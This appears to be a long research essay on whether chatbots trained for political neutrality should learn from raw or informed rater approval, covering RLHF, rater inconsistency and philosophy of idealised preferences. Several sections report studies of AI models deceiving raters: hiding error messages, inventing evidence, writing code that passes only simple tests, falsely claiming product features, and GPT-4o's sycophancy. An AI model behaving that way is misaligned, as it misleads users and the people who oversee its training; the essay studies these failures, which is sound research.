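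In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges where the same person had rated both. They counted two scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The median rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their pairs, but only 19.9% of all pairs conflicted. The two figures could differ this much if a few people rated many pairs consistently and many people rated only a few pairs. Someone with two pairs who gives conflicting scores on one has a rate of 50%, so 19.9% is a better guide to how often ratings conflict.

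In 44 of the conflicting pairs, the two exchanges were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these conflicts as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as careless reading, and one as a real opinion that had not settled. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

In a more telling case, one person scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply seemed suitably balanced one time and evasive the other. Maximum equal approval tends to select replies like this, and both reactions to them are reasonable. If something in a survey makes one side more likely to notice evasiveness, the reply will appear biased against that side.

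In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half had rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency was not just random noise that cancels out.

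The classification is based on only 44 cases, all of which the researchers selected because the scores conflicted. Many were trivial greetings such as "Hi there!", which people don't have considered views on, so these cases are weak evidence about how people rate an answer on abortion. The flipped labels also don't show that the consistent raters were right, and some labels may have flipped because fewer raters remained.

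Inconsistency is also different from ignorance. A reader who knows nothing about wages may give every tidy, two-sided answer an 80, while an economist may call the same answer fair one day and shallow the next. Briefing people might make their ratings steadier if it leads them to weigh many considerations every time instead of the one or two that come to mind, but it might also give them more reasons to waver. Researchers could test this by asking briefed and unbriefed people to rate the same answers twice, some weeks apart.

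Individual wavering matters less when researchers average many ratings. Among Resnick's workers who searched, the ratings of two random workers correlated at 0.47, but the averages of two random groups of 18 correlated at 0.94. In the Berkeley study, about 19 people rated each answer, or roughly nine on each side. If ratings within a side have a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented but plausible figure), the measured gap between the sides has a standard error of about 0.14, so an answer that both sides liked equally could easily show an imbalance of 0.1. Over the ten questions on an issue, the standard error falls to about 0.04. Raw approval is therefore stable enough to compare kinds of answer, but not to choose between two similar replies to one question. Averaging also does not remove influences that shift most raters on a side in the same direction, including their shared ignorance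 of a fact.

### From accuracy to fairness

An accuracy rating can be compared with the verdict of a journalist or fact-checker. Resnick and colleagues could therefore call it an improvement when workers on both sides moved closer to the journalists after searching. But they could not rule out bias in the journalists' verdicts. Liberals agreed with the journalists more than conservatives did, which could mean that the liberals were better informed or that the journalists shared their leanings. No outside expert can settle whether an answer fairly includes someone's perspective, because that person's own judgement is part of what fairness means here.

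The evidence applies best to the part of a fairness rating that depends on factual accuracy. People who learn that an answer misused a forecast will probably rate it lower, as the workers did with misleading articles. Accuracy may have little effect on ratings from people reading an answer for the first time, since few of those who liked PARETO's balanced answers mentioned it. It could matter more once a briefing has given them something to check the answer against.

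We can be much less confident that the two sides' fairness ratings will converge, because two people can agree that a claim is false and disagree about what to do about it. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Democrats had a 69% probability of wanting a platform to remove a false headline, and Republicans 34%. Republicans were also more than twice as likely to call the removal censorship. Similarly, the supporter and the opponent of the $15 minimum wage can learn from a briefing which forecast the chatbot should have used and may still disagree about how much space job losses deserve.

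## What does a model learn from raters who know too little?

If raters miss something in a survey, the score is misleading. Developers can also train an AI on people's ratings, and then whatever the raters missed can affect every answer the AI writes.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First, people rate a chatbot's answers or pick the better of two. The developer then trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements. If the raters chose between pairs of answers, developers usually assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

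1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score the reward model gives an answer. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Finally, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read the answers in this last step, so it can cover far more of them than people could rate.

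Training draws on the raters' knowledge in the first step, and the later steps don't add to it. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' choices, but they depend just as much on what the raters know.

Suppose a chatbot can answer the question about the minimum wage in two ways. The first answer leaves out a relevant study, which makes one side's case look stronger than it is. In this invented example, 70% of raters who have never heard of the study approve of that answer, but only 40% of those who know about it do. The second answer includes the study, and 60% of each group approve of it. If the developer collects ratings from the uninformed group, the reward model learns to score the first answer higher and the chatbot learns to leave the study out, whereas ratings from the informed group would train the chatbot to include it.

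Most pools of raters would include some people who know about the study and some who don't. If the share who know is *p*, approval of the first answer is 0.70 − 0.30*p*, which falls below 0.60 only when *p* is more than a third. Below that share, the informed raters lower the first answer's score without changing which answer wins. Recruiting more raters with the same mix of knowledge would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. The reward model must also score answers on other subjects, so it might learn a broader pattern, such as that answers without awkward evidence score well.

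### When raters see only part of what matters

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF produces when raters cannot see everything. In this theory, a rater sees only some features of a situation *s*, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the situation by the value she expects it to have, G_obs(*s*), which may differ from its true value, G(*s*). Ordinary RLHF maximises the average of G_obs, which measures how good the AI's behaviour looks, instead of the average of G.

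She can be wrong in either direction:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs(*s*) − G(*s*))

underestimation = max(0, G(*s*) − G_obs(*s*))

Lang and colleagues compared an AI that raters judge best, but that isn't, with one that is truly best but would not have won the raters' approval. They proved that if the same situation always looks the same to raters, the first AI must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, it makes raters overestimate it more than they overestimate the second AI, and so looks better. In overjustification, it performs worse than the second AI but makes raters underestimate it less, because it spends effort on showing its work.

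In the paper's main example, an AI installs software and a person rates it from a log. The AI can hide error messages, and it learns to do so if raters take a log without errors as a good sign. If raters are too suspicious of a log that shows nothing, the AI learns to print pages of detail that nobody wants.

Raters can't tell from the answer alone that a study was left out, just as they can't see a hidden error message. Raters who assume that a tidy, two-sided reply is complete will reward inflated answers, which look more complete than they are. Suspicious raters could cause the opposite problem by rewarding a chatbot that uses much of a 150-word answer to prove it is balanced, leaving little room for the arguments.

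Lang and colleagues asked what a developer could learn from ratings, and so how far it could correct for raters' ignorance, if it knew exactly what raters believe when they see each piece of behaviour. In their analysis, an operation B turns the true values, G, into the values raters expect. Suppose H is a change to G that some assignment of rewards to situations could produce. If B·H = 0, then G and G + H produce identical ratings, and no amount of data can distinguish them. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, correcting for the raters' beliefs led to the best behaviour in three and failed in the fourth because of this ambiguity.

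The same problem arises with the minimum wage. A reader who has not heard of the study can't tell from the first answer whether it exists. Her rating averages how she would judge the answer if the study existed and if it didn't, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The developer can't infer from that rating how she would judge the omission, and has to tell her about the study and ask again.

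The theory assumes a single rater with fixed values. Two opposing sides have different values and may suspect an answer of leaving out different things, so a developer would have to apply the theory to each side separately.

### Beliefs about the AI and instructions to raters

Raters' preferences also depend on their beliefs about the AI itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car learns from that preference but steers imperfectly, it may go over the edge. Raters would do better to assume the skill the car will have after training.

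Dandekar and colleagues put a limit on the damage. Let δ be the error in a rater's belief about the value of one action. J* is how well the AI would perform after training on preferences from an ideally informed rater, and J is how well it performs after training on this rater's. In a simplified setting, where preferences contain no random noise and the AI obeys all of them,

J ≥ J* − δ/(1 − γ)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, an error of 1 could lead to a loss of up to 10, because a bad early choice affects everything that follows. A chatbot that gives a single answer has no later steps, so γ can be 0 and the loss is at most δ.

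They also tested whether such beliefs affect real preferences. Some participants watched a video of a car driving well, some watched one of a car crashing, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. After quality checks, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only choices made with extremely high confidence. The evidence is modest, but it suggests how two sides might rate the same text differently. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a statistic may prefer a vague answer on wages to a definite one, and such experiences could be more common on one side.

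In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues changed people's stated preferences while keeping the goal the same. They taught participants a game in which a vehicle gains points for collecting coins and reaching a destination and loses a point for every move. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. People can judge a route by the points it has earned so far or by how good the driver's decisions were, and the researchers tried to move participants towards one standard or the other.

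Showing the relevant figure beside each route worked for both standards, with about 40 people in each group. Training people to calculate it also worked, with ten per group. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a smaller but significant effect. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved people slightly in the intended direction, but not significantly. The groups used to test the questions had only nine people each. When people trained on one game and then judged routes in another, only the simpler standard, points so far, carried over.

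Judging a short route in a game is very different from judging an answer about abortion. Still, the Berkeley raters also gave different verdicts when the statement changed from "approve" to "fair", possibly for the same reason. Training raters to ask what an answer leaves out might change their ratings even without a briefing on each issue, though a developer who teaches people how to judge also influences their verdicts. Raters may also try to influence the developer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and others in which people who knew they were training an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted. A partisan could likewise mark down an answer she thinks is fair.

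### More convincing but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on approval makes a model better or only more persuasive. It distinguishes three rewards: what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer; the approval of people with limited time; and an automatic substitute for that approval, usually a reward model, which the training maximises.

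The models answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs. For the passages, 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. They could consult the passage and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run the code. Both groups judged output the models produced before and after RLHF.

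| Task | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, automatic tests as the reward | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. On the passages, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, picked out quotations that seemed to support those answers, and invented more believable evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that passed the simple tests people tried but failed harder ones.

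In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind this experiment. The reward model for questions about passages was never given the passage, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. The model that wrote the answers received so little of the text that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of questions were impossible to answer from it, so the model could do little except guess and sound convincing.

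They re-ran the version with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full text. They also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the text again, the model learned little beyond guessing, although reward did not rise while accuracy fell, as it had in the first run. Missing text therefore does not fully explain the first result, but the model learned far more with the full text.

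Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. They accept that training on human feedback can give a model reasons to mislead, and doubt only that Wen's numbers show how often this happens in normal practice. For political answers, their correction is as useful as the original experiment. A reward model without the source learned to favour plausible arguments, but with the source it could favour correct ones. However, the researchers restored the source to both the writer and the reward model, so the improvement does not show how much a better-informed reward model would achieve alone.

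### Rating an answer after learning the consequences

A shopping experiment comes closer to comparing raw and informed approval. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers who wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see each product's details, but the customer could not. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from hindsight ratings, given after the rater found out something about the result of the purchase. During training, a larger language model played both the customer and the rater and simulated the outcomes.

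The version trained on immediate ratings learned to say that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. The researchers then tested both versions with 200 people.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after buyers learned whether the product met their needs (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
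| Benefit to the customer (−1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

A researcher who looked only at the first row would have concluded that the chatbots were equally good. But one was misleading its customers, who could not tell until they had the missing information.

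According to Liang and colleagues, hindsight helps because the chatbot's words do not affect the simulated outcome. A chatbot can raise a customer's hopes about a television but can't change whether the television has 8K resolution, so it gains nothing from raising false hopes. The simulation can be imperfect as long as the advice doesn't affect it. The same condition should apply to a briefing for political raters, because a chatbot that writes both the answer and the briefing can leave the same study out of both.

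Raters can rarely check a political answer against its consequences, the way a customer can soon judge a purchase. A voter may never learn what a $15 minimum wage did to employment in her town, and economists may still be arguing about it years later. A briefing can tell her about the existing evidence, but that evidence is less decisive than an outcome.

### Users' thumbs and GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, too eager to please, and had to start withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

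The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". But it concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward signal and that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the new model seemed slightly "off" before the release, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups.

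This is the company's own diagnosis, and it doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The users were also missing different information than the shoppers were. Someone who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up may fully understand that reply, but she is less likely to know what it would be like to get such replies every day, or what happens to people who act on them.

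The episode also concerns users, whereas most of the experiments above concern people recruited to rate answers. Chandna and colleagues consider this difference important, and say that training on users' feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people. The person who rates a political answer is usually the person who asked the question, so only one side votes on each answer. The Berkeley raters approved most of answers that argued their own position, so a chatbot trained on users' votes would probably learn to agree with whoever is asking.

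Maximum equal approval offers some protection against flattery of one side, because the other side rates the answer too. It protects less well against flattery of both sides. A reply that praises both for their thoughtful concerns could score well with each without telling either anything new.

### What carries over to political answers

The questions about Wen's passages and Liang's televisions had correct answers, so the researchers could show that the raters were wrong. The question of whether the minimum wage should be $15 has no such answer, and a developer can't look up whether a reply about it is fair.

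People can still check for some of the faults that training might encourage. Anyone with the source can see that a chatbot has used a forecast for a much larger wage increase than the one being discussed. A careful reader can notice that a reply gives job losses as a number of people and pay rises as a small percentage, which makes the losses sound bigger. It is also easy to confirm that an answer leaves out a particular study, but harder to say whether it should have included that study, because the two sides may disagree about which studies matter.

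The experiments therefore support the conclusion that training on raw approval can reward faults that raters cannot see, and that better-informed ratings would penalise some of those faults. They do not imply that informed people on opposing sides would agree on one answer.

Briefed raters also see only part of what matters. A chatbot trained on their approval learns to satisfy people who have read a particular briefing, so if the briefing omits a study, training can reward the chatbot for omitting it too. A developer could vary the briefings or have some raters look for faults on their own, so that the chatbot cannot do well by matching one document.

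### Could the two sides police each other?

Stray and colleagues hope that opposing raters will supply much of the missing scrutiny. They know of no widely accepted standard that separates fair persuasion from manipulation in every case, so they rely on each side to reject weak arguments for its own position and misleading ones for the other. An answer with a misleading claim would then lose support on the side the claim harms, and the point of equal approval would move away from that answer. They add that answers chosen this way would spread true beliefs if factual arguments are also more persuasive. They leave both ideas to future research.

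In the earlier invented example, suppose the omitted study helps opponents of the $15 minimum, and a share *p* of opponents know about it but no supporters do. The two sides are the same size. Approval of the answer without the study is 0.70 among supporters and 0.70 − 0.30*p* among opponents, while the fuller answer gets 0.60 from each. A developer who averages all the ratings will favour the fuller answer only if more than two thirds of opponents know about the study. Under maximum equal approval, the fuller answer wins if more than a third know, because opponents then prefer it, which puts it on the Pareto frontier, and both sides approve of it equally.

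To train a chatbot this way, a developer could build a separate reward model for each side and use the lower of the two predicted scores as the reward. Separating the sides helps only if enough people on the side harmed by an omission know what was left out. If only a tenth of opponents have heard of the study, the answer that omits it scores higher with both sides than the fuller one, so the rule selects it. The two sides also have little reason to object to an error that suits them both.

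The formula also treats every loss of approval alike. Opponents might give an answer 0.40 because it misuses a forecast, or because it correctly reports a finding they dislike. Either way, training would push the chatbot to drop the claim. Mutual policing would make answers more factual only if people object more strongly to false claims than to unwelcome true ones, but raters who cannot check a claim must judge it mostly by whether they like it.

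## Why might informed approval carry more authority?

A company that wants to know which headline will attract the most readers should test the options on people who haven't read the story, because better-informed people would give it the wrong answer. Whether better-informed people would give a developer the right answer about neutrality depends on what neutrality is for. Stray and colleagues describe two purposes, keeping both sides trusting the same source and treating both sides fairly. They use both to defend maximum equal approval, but the two purposes favour different raters.

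### Keeping both sides' trust

The trust account comes from work on mediation. A mediator is useful only while both parties keep listening to her, and Stray and colleagues think the same is true of an AI that answers political questions. If liberals and conservatives each move to a chatbot that agrees with them, they lose a shared source of information, which makes all their other disagreements harder to settle. Stray and colleagues accept that some AI systems may be built for advocacy, but they want several that nearly everyone trusts.

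On this account, raw approval seems close to what matters, because the developer needs ordinary readers' trust, and almost everyone who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage reads the reply without a briefing. An answer that well-briefed people admire and ordinary readers reject as slanted would fail. In the Berkeley data, people who approved of an answer also tended to say that they trusted the AI and would use it again, which suggests that approval and trust are linked. But participants gave all these ratings in one sitting, and Stray and colleagues note that readers' ratings of news for accuracy, fairness and honesty mostly reflect a single overall impression. The correlation shows that people who liked an answer tended to trust the AI at that moment, but it is little evidence of whether they would still trust it a year later.

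Trust based on ignorance can collapse when people learn the truth. The shoppers whose chatbot had learned from immediate ratings were satisfied until they found out what they had bought. Voters rarely get such clear evidence that an answer was misleading, so they could go on trusting it for years. But campaigners have good reason to look for slanted answers and publicise them.

How much this matters depends on how many readers find out. In the earlier invented example, a briefing turned supporters against answer 1, the one with the misused forecast, and made them like answer 2 slightly more. If a share *q* of readers on each side eventually learns what the briefing would have told them, supporters' average approval is

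answer 1: 0.70 − 0.15*q*

answer 2: 0.62 + 0.04*q*

The two are equal when *q* is about 0.42. If more readers than that find out, answer 2 wins under maximum equal approval, and if fewer do, answer 1 still wins. The real threshold may be lower, because someone who catches a chatbot misusing a forecast may stop trusting its other answers too. So even a developer who cares only about trust can use informed approval to predict what will happen when people learn more.

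A mathematical model that Stray and colleagues cite gives another reason to doubt that first reactions are enough. In the model, published in 2003, the political scientist Andrew Kydd found that a mediator who cares only about preventing a fight has trouble being believed. Each side knows she would tell it to back down whether or not its opponent was really determined, and it will more readily believe such advice from someone who shares its interests. A chatbot trained to please both sides is in a similar position. Readers who know about the training may wonder whether a reply includes opposing arguments because they are good or because omitting them would have lowered approval. Approval from people who had checked the reply would give those readers some reassurance.

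### Treating both sides fairly

Trust also doesn't require fairness. Stray and colleagues mention that mediators with close ties to one party sometimes succeed, and that people might come to trust an AI that openly takes a side. If the purpose of neutrality is to treat people fairly, their approval of an answer is only evidence that it treats them fairly.

Stray and colleagues support the fairness account by citing John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, who all had in mind people better placed to judge than someone reading about carbon taxes for the first time. Mill wanted people to hear opposing views from those who believe them and in their most persuasive form, which a newcomer to the debate can't recognise. Habermas held that a norm is valid if everyone affected could agree to it in a rational discussion, which is much closer to approval given after deliberation than to a survey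 response.

Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Stray and colleagues use this idea to justify counting the two sides equally, and it does support that. But people behind the veil know the general facts of economics and psychology, and lack only the knowledge that would let them favour themselves. Someone giving raw approval knows exactly which side she is on and may know very little economics. A briefing can give her the missing facts, but she will still know which side she is on.

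Informed approval is probably better evidence that answers are free of factual faults, as the experiments with news articles suggest, provided that the information is good. It may not be better evidence of balance, since the partisans who said they knew most disagreed most about the Beirut coverage, and they could not all have been right about the same tape. The fairness account is therefore a reason to prefer information that helps people tell fair answers from unfair ones, and a developer has to show that a particular briefing does this.

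Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who supply evidence from raters who exercise authority. Evidence gives a developer a reason to believe something, and its strength depends on what the rater knows. Authority gives the developer a reason to act because of who the raters are. Raters can have authority if they are a representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be guided by them, somewhat like a small legislature. Coyne assigns political controversies to the authority model, including whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election, although who won is a factual question.

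On that model, an economist's approval counts for no more than anyone else's. But Coyne thinks the two roles can be combined, and borrows the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries. We have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because the jurors were chosen at random and because they tend to get it right. Jurors also hear the evidence before they vote. A developer who admits only people who pass an economics quiz gets better-informed raters but loses the representative sample. Recruiting a random sample and then briefing everyone in it can make the raters better informed and keep the sample representative, as long as people on both sides drop out at similar rates.

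### What people would want if they knew more

Philosophers have long debated whether a person's well-being depends on her actual wishes or her informed ones. Someone who mistakes a glass of bleach for water wants to drink it, but drinking it would not be good for her. On full-information accounts, what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. The idea goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century, and the best-known modern versions support informed approval in different ways.

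In 1979, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the relevant information available to her. On this model, a developer should give weight to approval that survives a briefing. Skimming a page of statistics would hardly count, because the person must imagine the facts vividly as well as know them.

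The economist John Harsanyi thought the preferences that mattered were those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind for making a choice. This standard would favour giving raters time and a calm setting as well as a fact sheet. Harsanyi also excluded preferences that come from spite or envy when he worked out what is best for society. A developer who followed him would discount a low rating from someone who merely resented seeing the other side's case, although the developer couldn't tell the rater's motive from a survey score.

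In Peter Railton's version, the informed person acts as an adviser, and what is good for someone is what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want. A post on the LessWrong forum by crazy88 and a co-author explains why this extra step is needed. A person going to the cinema should look up when the film starts, but her fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look it up. Raters have the same problem. After an hour with a briefing, the supporter of the $15 minimum wage has no use for a 150-word summary and may find it thin. Railton's approach would have her judge whether it was a good reply for the person she was an hour earlier.

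Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that our informed self could reasonably want for us only what it could reliably explain to us. By this standard, a briefed rater can fairly object that a chatbot omitted the most important study, but not that it failed to include everything she has just learned, since a 150-word answer couldn't convey all of it.

### Nobody can know everything at once

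Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives properly, a person may have to know what each is like from the inside, and some experiences rule out others. Someone who has kissed many people while sampling other lives can no longer find out what a kiss is like for a person who has never had one. She might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but she would then be looking back on each life from a very different point of view, and the process might drive her mad.

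Sobel also objects that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many possible informed selves, and they may give conflicting advice. He adds that an informed self used to perfection might look at her ordinary life and conclude that she would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati makes two related criticisms, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. First, the informed adviser may care about things that the actual person does not. To understand how a blunt man hurts his friends, his adviser must feel for them, but the man himself may not, and so may see no reason to listen. Second, Rosati doubts that such an adviser could exist, because anyone who could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute insensitivity from the inside would be too changeable to have a stable personality on which to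 base a preference.

Norlin replies that these arguments affect only theories that require a person to know everything about her options. A theory that asked what she would want when calm and aware of the available information would largely avoid them, and Rosati herself uses a similar condition. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer gwern, quotes the philosopher Mark Murphy making much the same point. It adds that Sobel's argument requires an ideal judge who never makes a mistake, a standard that no way of making moral decisions could meet. The post by crazy88 similarly distinguishes a definition of what is good for someone, which must be right in every case, from a method for finding out, which only has to be accurate enough.

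A briefing on the minimum wage is a modest method of this kind. Raters don't need to have lived two lives to notice that a reply misused a forecast. But some of Sobel's worries still apply on a smaller scale. Raters can learn from a briefing how many people earn less than $15 an hour without learning what it is like to live on that wage, or to close a shop because of the payroll. They may also reach different verdicts depending on which side's evidence they read last, and it would be arbitrary to treat one of those verdicts as the informed one. And like the adviser who despises ordinary life, a rater who has just read 30 pages may look down on every short answer, which would lower the scores without helping the developer learn which answer was fairer.

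Rosati's first criticism is harder to avoid, because information can change what a person cares about. If discussion makes the supporter more sympathetic to small employers, her earlier self may ask why she should defer to someone with different sympathies. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting people's ideals among the things that motivate them now. A reader who already wants to be fair-minded would then have her own reason to listen to her better-informed self, but other readers would not.

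### Why correct a judgement at all?

David Enoch's 2005 article *Why Idealize?* raises a difficulty that would remain even if people could be fully informed. He compares desires to a watch. Charging the battery and cleaning the mechanism makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, no reading could be wrong and this reason for maintaining it would disappear. Similarly, if things are good for people because people want them, better information seems to have nothing to correct. Enoch concludes that philosophers who appeal to idealised desires, such as those people would have if fully informed, are either treating desires as evidence of a value that doesn't depend on them, which most of these philosophers deny, or adjusting the theory until it gives plausible results.

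If maximum equal approval is evidence that an answer is fair, a developer has the ordinary reason to improve that evidence. If an answer is neutral simply because both sides approve of it, there is no obvious reason to prefer one set of reactions to another, but then no rater could discover that she had been wrong to approve. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, raises this objection to the view that an action is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it, since reflection has no purpose if holding an attitude is enough to make it right.

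Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends idealisation against Enoch, despite his earlier attack on full information. He imagines a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she pictures, which differs from the one she would have. Desires formed with an accurate picture are, in Sobel's words, "more genuinely for their object". He compares this to an ice cream taste test, where the organisers can vary the order of the flavours and have people cleanse their palates without having decided which flavour ought to win.

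This reasoning applies well to a chatbot's reply. The supporter approved of the reply believing it was a complete account of the debate, which it wasn't. Telling her about the omission lets her judge the reply as it is, and a developer can justify telling her without first defining fairness.

But it doesn't justify every effect of a briefing. An hour of reading may also change her opinion of the policy or make her like her opponents more, which is more like acquiring a new taste than cleansing the palate. Dorsey says in the abstract of a talk that both critics and defenders of idealisation have missed how different its roles in a theory can be. For raters, two such roles are correcting a mistake about the text and changing what they value, and Sobel's argument mainly supports the first. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

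### Citizens as they are and as they might be

Political philosophers face a similar problem when they ask what could justify a state's power over people who disagree. Many liberals answer that the state's basic principles must be acceptable to every citizen. But some citizens have their facts wrong, and others don't accept their neighbours as equals. If all of them had a veto, hardly any principle would be acceptable to everyone.

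Rawls therefore required that principles be acceptable to reasonable citizens, who are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them, and who accept that sincere people will go on disagreeing. Jonathan Quong idealises further by addressing his justification to citizens who already accept that people are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation, so a real person's rejection of those ideas doesn't count against the justification.

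In Gerald Gaus's account, a citizen has a reason if she would recognise it after a respectable amount of good reasoning from her own beliefs and values. Kevin Vallier defends a similar position, moderate idealisation, against radical idealisation, in which people have full information and reason perfectly. He worries, among other things, that radical idealisation can attribute to people reasons they could never recognise as their own. Rosati has the same worry about the informed adviser.

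A short briefing fits moderate idealisation fairly well. It gives the supporter evidence that she could have found and understood herself, and she weighs it by her own values. A full deliberation is closer to radical idealisation because it adds experts, opponents and several days of thought, although the participants in Dallas still lacked full information and perfect reasoning when they left. They also felt warmer towards the other party afterwards, which Gaus's standard does not require but which made them more like Rawls's reasonable citizens. A developer who chooses deliberated approval is therefore idealising raters' attitudes as well as their knowledge. The fairness account can partly justify this, because giving opponents their due is part of judging fairly. The trust account supports it less, since most users will never take part in such a discussion.

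Enoch has also criticised public justification. With too little idealisation, someone will reject any given principle, while with enough of it, everyone would accept whatever principles are correct and their agreement would add nothing. Enoch doubts that there is a good reason to stop at any particular point in between. He also objects that a theory meant to answer real people's objections ends up answering those of imaginary people.

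Some of this criticism has less force against informed approval. Maximum equal approval never requires unanimity, so a developer does not have to idealise anyone to get a result. Briefed raters are also real people whose verdicts can surprise the developer, whereas Quong's citizens accept liberal ideas by definition. The developer must still decide how much to inform raters, because an hour's briefing, a weekend's discussion and a year's study might each lead to a different answer. That choice would matter little if ratings stopped changing after the first hour, but if they kept changing, the developer would need a further argument for calling one of them "the informed verdict".

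### Preferring an answer and judging it fair

The philosopher Iason Gabriel sets out the same options for AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). A developer could align a system with people's revealed preferences, shown by their behaviour, or with their informed preferences, which they would have if they were rational and knew the facts. Behaviour, such as a user's thumbs-up, is easier to observe. But people sometimes choose what harms them, and their choices are weak evidence of what they think of options they have never met. Informed preferences avoid some of these problems, but somebody has to decide what to correct, and a rational, well-informed person may still want things that are unfair to others. Gabriel therefore turns from preferences to principles that people with different moral views could endorse as fair.

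Full-information accounts such as Brandt's and Railton's offer only limited support for using informed approval to test neutrality. Brandt and Railton were concerned with what is worth wanting or good for a person, and that person's informed wishes have a special claim to settle the question because it is her own life. An answer about the minimum wage also affects people who disagree with her. Suppose a supporter of a $15 minimum wage finishes a briefing on the issue and still prefers a reply that argues only for $15, because she hopes it will persuade other readers. She has made no factual mistake, and Brandt might well call her preference rational, but it isn't evidence that the reply treats her opponents fairly.

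She does have a special claim to judge how the reply presents her own position. She knows which reasons matter to her, and after the briefing she also knows how strong a case can be made for them. Sobel's and Enoch's objections are much weaker here, because she doesn't need to have lived other lives to check whether the reply contains her reasons. She has no such claim over the paragraph on job losses. She can check its figures, but her opponent is better placed to judge whether it presents his view fairly, and he too should know the evidence first. The case for informed approval is therefore strongest when raters judge whether an answer is fair to each side, and much weaker when they only say whether they approve of it, as in the Berkeley study's main results.

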